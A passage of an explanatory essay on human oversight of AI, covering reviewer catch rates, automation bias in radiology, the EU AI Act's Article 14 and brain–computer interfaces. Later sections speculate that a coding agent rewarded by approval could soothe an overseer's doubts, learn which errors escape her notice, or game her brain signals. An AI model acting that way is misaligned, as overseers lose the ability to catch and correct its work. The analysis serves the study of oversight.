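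The five-or-five-hundred example depends on that skill too. If one dangerous action is placed at random among 500 requests, the reviewer has about a 27% chance of catching it, which is the average of *r* over all 500 reviews by Turan's formula with *C* = 25. A reviewer with five requests is still fresh and always catches the action if the guard includes it among the five. The quieter guard is therefore safer if it picks out the dangerous action more than 27% of the time. If it chose five actions at random, it would include the dangerous one only 1% of the time.

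After 50 prompts, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers was about 70% lower than at the start. Turan's model is only roughly comparable, but its drop at the fiftieth review is 50% if *C* is 25 and 80% if *C* is 10, so the assumed rate of decline isn't absurd. The assumed starting catch rate of 100% is far too high, however, since the testers began at about 17%. A reviewer that weak needs better information about each command as well as fewer commands.

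### Radiologists with an AI reader

Breast-cancer screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together in practice. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and screening found 73.8%. The AI-supported group had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in that group, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

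The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI therefore directed scarce attention to the cases most likely to need it, which is what Turan wants from a guard. The radiologists could still look at the image, which the AI had not made.

The trial compared two entire workflows. It showed that the AI-supported one found more cancers, but not how often radiologists corrected the AI or accepted its mistakes. Cancers that the AI scored as low risk also had one human reader instead of the usual two, so human checking was weakest where the AI had missed a cancer.

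In a smaller experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
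| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group did far worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. They could see the image throughout, so access to independent evidence did not fully protect them. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, and the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. The finding is consistent with the Swedish result, because an AI that is seldom wrong can raise the overall detection rate even if people handle its errors badly.

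A radiologist using AI resembles an overseer only in part. She judges the patient, with the AI as one source of advice, while the maintainer judges the AI's own work and gets much of her information about that work from the AI. The mammography software gives a score and marks on an image, and it cannot argue for its conclusion or adapt to the person reading. Its mistakes may be systematic, but they did not come from training it to win her approval. Doctors also eventually learn who had cancer, so the trial could count missed cases, whereas a maintainer may never learn that a change she approved was unsafe. The Swedish trial therefore shows that a well-tested AI can make good use of expert attention, but it is much weaker evidence that experts can catch an AI that gains from evading their checks.

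### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the definition.

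Under the Act as passed in 2024, this was to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act assumes oversight works without giving evidence for it. They warn that a person whose role is to approve a computer's decision can provide only "a veneer of human oversight" over an automatic process. They think a person in the loop can be effective, but that the organisation has to design for it and make a substantive argument that the arrangement works.

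There is little evidence that knowing about automation bias reduces it. Training and instructions did not prevent the bias in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, and the warnings in the book-buying experiment made no clear difference. There is somewhat better evidence, from the process-control experiment and the paid quizzes, that direct experience of an AI's mistakes helps. Showing reviewers real errors from the system they oversee would probably do more good than telling them that automation bias exists.

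Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, and an organisation that doesn't measure this share cannot know whether its oversight works. It could measure it by planting errors, as Anthropic did. A maintainer's team could slip a faulty change into her queue every week or two, with a safeguard that stops it from reaching users, and record whether she approves it. If she caught three out of twenty, the team would do better to send her fewer changes, or to put the failed test at the top of the page, than to give her more training about bias.

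## Brain–computer interfaces as a link between overseer and AI

A more radical way to widen the channel would be to connect the overseer's brain to the AI. A brain–computer interface records the activity of nerve cells, and software translates it into words, cursor movements or other commands. Some interfaces also send signals to the brain by stimulating it. Today's trials mostly aim to restore abilities lost to paralysis or disease, but some founders of companies developing these interfaces also want to link healthy people to AI. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a neural link helps people oversee an AI. The relevant evidence comes from medical trials and studies of how fast people think and act, and much of the rest of the discussion is conjecture.

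### The case for a faster link

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, gives AI safety as one of its long-term purposes. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an interview from August 2024, he argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI can serve what people want only if they can tell it what that is.
2. People send information very slowly by a computer's standards.
3. This weakens the connection between what people collectively want and what AI does.
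4. So a much faster output from the brain would make AI easier to align.

Musk says that human output averages less than one bit per second over a day. He counts each word as one bit, but the average stays below one bit per second even at a more realistic five bits or so a word. At that rate, someone who speaks 16,000 words a day sends 80,000 bits in 86,400 seconds. Musk thinks implants could increase output a thousandfold or even a millionfold. He says only that this "may help" with safety, and he concedes that slow speech has a benefit, because people who can say only a few things have to work out what matters most.

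In a 2021 forum post, the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three ways neural interfaces might matter for AI: they could make people more intelligent, let them merge with AI, or give developers more direct data about what people value. The third would be useful even if nobody thought any faster. For example, a maintainer's hunch that a code change is wrong might produce a signal that an AI could learn from, which would partly answer Wei Dai's worry about knowledge that people can't put into words.

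Several companies hope to avoid implanting electrodes. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it would work on ultrasound and on molecules that connect with neurons. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound and no surgery. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows a detailed image of blood vessels in a living brain, taken through the skull. Aleph expects the method to record a million separate points. But blood flow takes seconds to respond to nerve activity, so even a scanner that records a million points could be slow.

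### Reading words from the brain

In the latest figures from Neuralink's speech trial, dated 28 October 2026, one participant with the paralysing disease ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use (IT之家, *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, 2026). The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of words wrong. Neuralink has not published a full paper, and the trial, which plans to recruit about six people, mainly measures safety. 老孙去也 points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) that outsiders don't know whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was free to choose the words.

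The table compares this result with earlier trials and with ordinary typing and speech. The last column uses a conversion from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which assumes five characters per word and one bit per character. The conversion does not account for errors.

| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | – | 13 |
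| Expert typing | 120 | – | 10 |
| UCSF speech implant (2023) | 78 | about 25% | 6.5 |
| Neuralink speech implant (2026) | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Stanford speech implant (2023) | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 |
| Implant that reads imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | – | 1.5 |

The trials used different electrodes and tests, so the table is not a ranking. The UCSF system, for example, had a vocabulary of only about a thousand words.

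The best evidence of everyday use comes from UC Davis, where a man with ALS used a speech implant at home for 19 months. 老孙去也 reports a total of more than 3,800 hours and 180,000 sentences, and Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he works full time and doesn't need researchers present. The totals imply about 47 sentences per hour of use, or less than one a minute. He spent some of that time listening or doing other things on the computer, so this average doesn't measure his top speed, but it suggests that the link had unused capacity for much of the day.

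Accuracy may matter more than speed for an overseer, because losing the word "not" can turn a rejection into an approval. If errors occurred independently, a 20-word instruction would arrive intact 30% of the time at Neuralink's error rate (0.942²⁰ ≈ 0.30). In the UC Davis study, 99.2% of words were right when the man was given sentences to say. At that accuracy, the same instruction would arrive intact 85% of the time.

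Researchers often ask participants to repeat set sentences, which is easier to score than free conversation. But Paradromics, another implant company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

Implants can also move a cursor. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second when clicking squares in a grid. Devices that don't need surgery can be far slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found rates of 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for a headband and about 5 to 6 for a mouse. A maintainer who can type would therefore lose speed by switching to any of these devices, but an implant could let one who has lost the use of her hands and voice do the job.

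### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that faster interfaces will run into a limit in the person using them. They estimate how many alternatives someone chooses among or takes in, ignore variations that don't matter to the task, and divide the number of bits by the time taken:

- An expert typist produces 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each one carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second.
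- A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements. A champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for 5.5 seconds, taking in 65 / 5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second.
- A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. A memory champion learned one in 12.74 seconds, at about 18 bits per second.

The champion moves little while studying the cube before the blindfolded solve. If slow hands were the main limit, studying it should take much less time than solving it, but the two phases take about the same time. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, about a hundred million times what a person uses.

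Zheng and Meister use "the Musk illusion" to mean the belief that speech holds back a much faster mind. People could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as if they could have them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Their table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Estimates for speech also vary with the method. One study of 17 languages found 39 bits per second, while *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) found about 13 for English conversation. The lower figure accounts for context by using a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from those before it. By the same reasoning, an overseer's words carry less new information to an AI that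 knows her well, though they may be just as useful.

The main published objection to the estimate is a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises it, they hold that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. To illustrate the gap, Paradromics calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions per group, takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

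This objection does little to support faster oversight, because reviewing a code change is a deliberate task. Sauerbrei himself called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises a more relevant doubt. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that nobody has yet measured. Jiang doubts that it would be orders of magnitude faster, since the brain evolved to control a body at the body's pace. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can overcome the limit.

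### How much time a link would save

Suppose a maintainer spends 18 minutes reading and thinking about a change and two minutes typing her comments. A link that made her output a thousand times faster would save almost all of those two minutes, so she could review about 11% more changes (20 / 18 ≈ 1.11). Her verdict takes only one bit, which she can already send with a click.

Faster input would not obviously help either, because the overseer's eyes already deliver far more information than she can make sense of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection to neural interfaces in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the whole code change were sent straight to her visual cortex, she would still have to work out whether it was safe.

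Musk's argument is stronger for giving instructions than for checking work, because someone describing what she wants from an AI may have a lot to say. But if she can make choices at only about 10 bits a second, expert typing is already close to that limit, and she might gain more from an AI that asked better questions than from a faster interface.

### Signals the overseer didn't choose to send

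Jiang distinguishes the signals that an interface records, the mental states that software can decode from them, and the messages that the user recognises and confirms as her own. Adding electrodes can greatly increase the first two while barely increasing the third. So if a link carried thousands of bits per second, most of them would probably convey things she had not decided to say, which might include where her attention was, how tired she felt, or a word she had considered and rejected. Jiang compares such an interface to a side-channel probe, a device that extracts information from signals a system gives off unintentionally.

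Researchers have already decoded some signals of this kind. In 2017 Salazar-Gomez and colleagues put electrode caps on people watching a robot choose between two targets. When the robot reached for the wrong one, software tried to detect the brain's response to the mistake and make the robot switch. This is the closest experiment to oversight through a neural link, but because the people already knew which target was right, it tested only whether a machine could detect their disagreement, not whether the link helped them find an error.

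Other experiments have decoded language that people did not say aloud. In 2023 Tang and colleagues used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. Each person first had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner, and could defeat the decoder by silently doing something else, such as telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues used brain implants to decode imagined sentences with up to 74% accuracy. They also detected some number words while participants counted shapes on a screen, even though the participants had not been asked to say the numbers in their heads.

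These results don't show that an AI could read an overseer's doubts about a code change. If it could, it would know about her doubts before she asked a question. An honest agent might then explain the part that worried her. An agent that benefited from her approval might reassure her until the doubt faded, or learn which kinds of error never made her doubtful. The experiments on personalised persuasion did not give the AI access to brain signals.

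Training on such signals could make the problem worse. Suppose developers rewarded a coding agent whenever its work produced no sign of doubt in the maintainer's brain. That would invite judge hacking that targets her brain signals instead of her verdicts. She would have less control over those signals than over a verdict, which she could withhold, because she couldn't choose not to feel reassured.

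### Writing to the brain

Interfaces that write to the brain or sensory nerves mostly convey simple sensations. The main exception is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve and lets many deaf people follow speech. In a 2021 experiment by Flesher and colleagues, a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm about twice as fast when stimulation gave him a sense of touch. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that all recipients of retinal implants were still legally blind, but in a trial published the following year, most participants could read letters or words through a newer implant. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists its studies of device control and speech as active and its visual implant as "upcoming".

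None of these devices can put an explanation of a code change into someone's mind. Jiang argues that skills such as playing the piano could not be uploaded either, because they depend on how each person's brain has learned to work with their body. He leaves open whether factual knowledge could be uploaded.

BrainNet, a 2019 experiment by Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues, sent simple advice between people's brains. Two people who could see where a falling block had to land in a game like Tetris advised a third, who controlled the block but could not see the target. The advisers sent their signals through electrode caps, and a magnetic pulse made the third person see a flash that meant "rotate". Five groups made the right choice 81% of the time on average. When the researchers corrupted one adviser's signals, the receivers learned to rely on the other. So people could judge an adviser's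 reliability even through a one-bit neural link, at least when they played repeatedly and one adviser was often wrong.

Stimulation can also affect decisions without conveying a message. People normally slow down when two options are close in value. In 2007 Frank and colleagues found that patients with Parkinson's disease did not slow down in this way while their deep brain stimulators were switched on. This was a side effect of treatment, and nobody has shown that an AI could use stimulation to get a particular verdict. But the finding makes it plausible that a write-in link could make an overseer hastier without giving her any argument to resist.

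Such influence would be hard to review afterwards. If a written summary misleads a maintainer, a colleague can read the same summary and compare it with the code. A device could keep a complete log of its electrical pulses, but their effect would depend on the maintainer's brain at that moment, so neither a colleague nor a warden AI could tell from the log what she experienced.

### Consent, filters and neural-data laws

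Jiang's main safeguard is confirmation: nothing counts as the user's message until she approves it. At 75 words per minute, a 30-word comment takes 24 seconds to send. If she reads it back at 240 words per minute, that adds 7.5 seconds and lowers her effective speed to 57 words per minute. Confirmation also protects only what the device treats as a message, so the AI could still learn from her raw signals if it received them.

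Filtering on the device could keep those signals from the AI. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to ignore imagined speech and respond only when people tried to speak. They also tested a lock that opened when the user imagined a particular phrase, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. Both methods address unspoken words, so keeping attention and fatigue private would take a stricter rule, such as sending the AI only confirmed text.

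A one-way link only partly protects the overseer. If the device can only read, the AI can't stimulate her brain, but it can use the readings to choose the next words on her screen. A device that only writes would hide her reactions from the AI but let it stimulate her brain.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2024 Colorado and California became the first US states to add neural data to their privacy laws. California treats neural data as sensitive personal information but excludes anything inferred from non-neural data, so a guess about fatigue based on typing speed would not count. Colorado's definition covers only data used to identify someone. Privacy laws like these mainly govern how companies collect and use data. They offer less protection to an overseer who has agreed to share her signals, especially if she could lose her job for refusing.

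An employer could get some of the benefit without giving the AI access to the overseer's brain. For example, a headset that detected drowsiness could send one bit to the project's own server. The server would then hold back the coding agent's next change until she had rested, and the agent would see only a delay.
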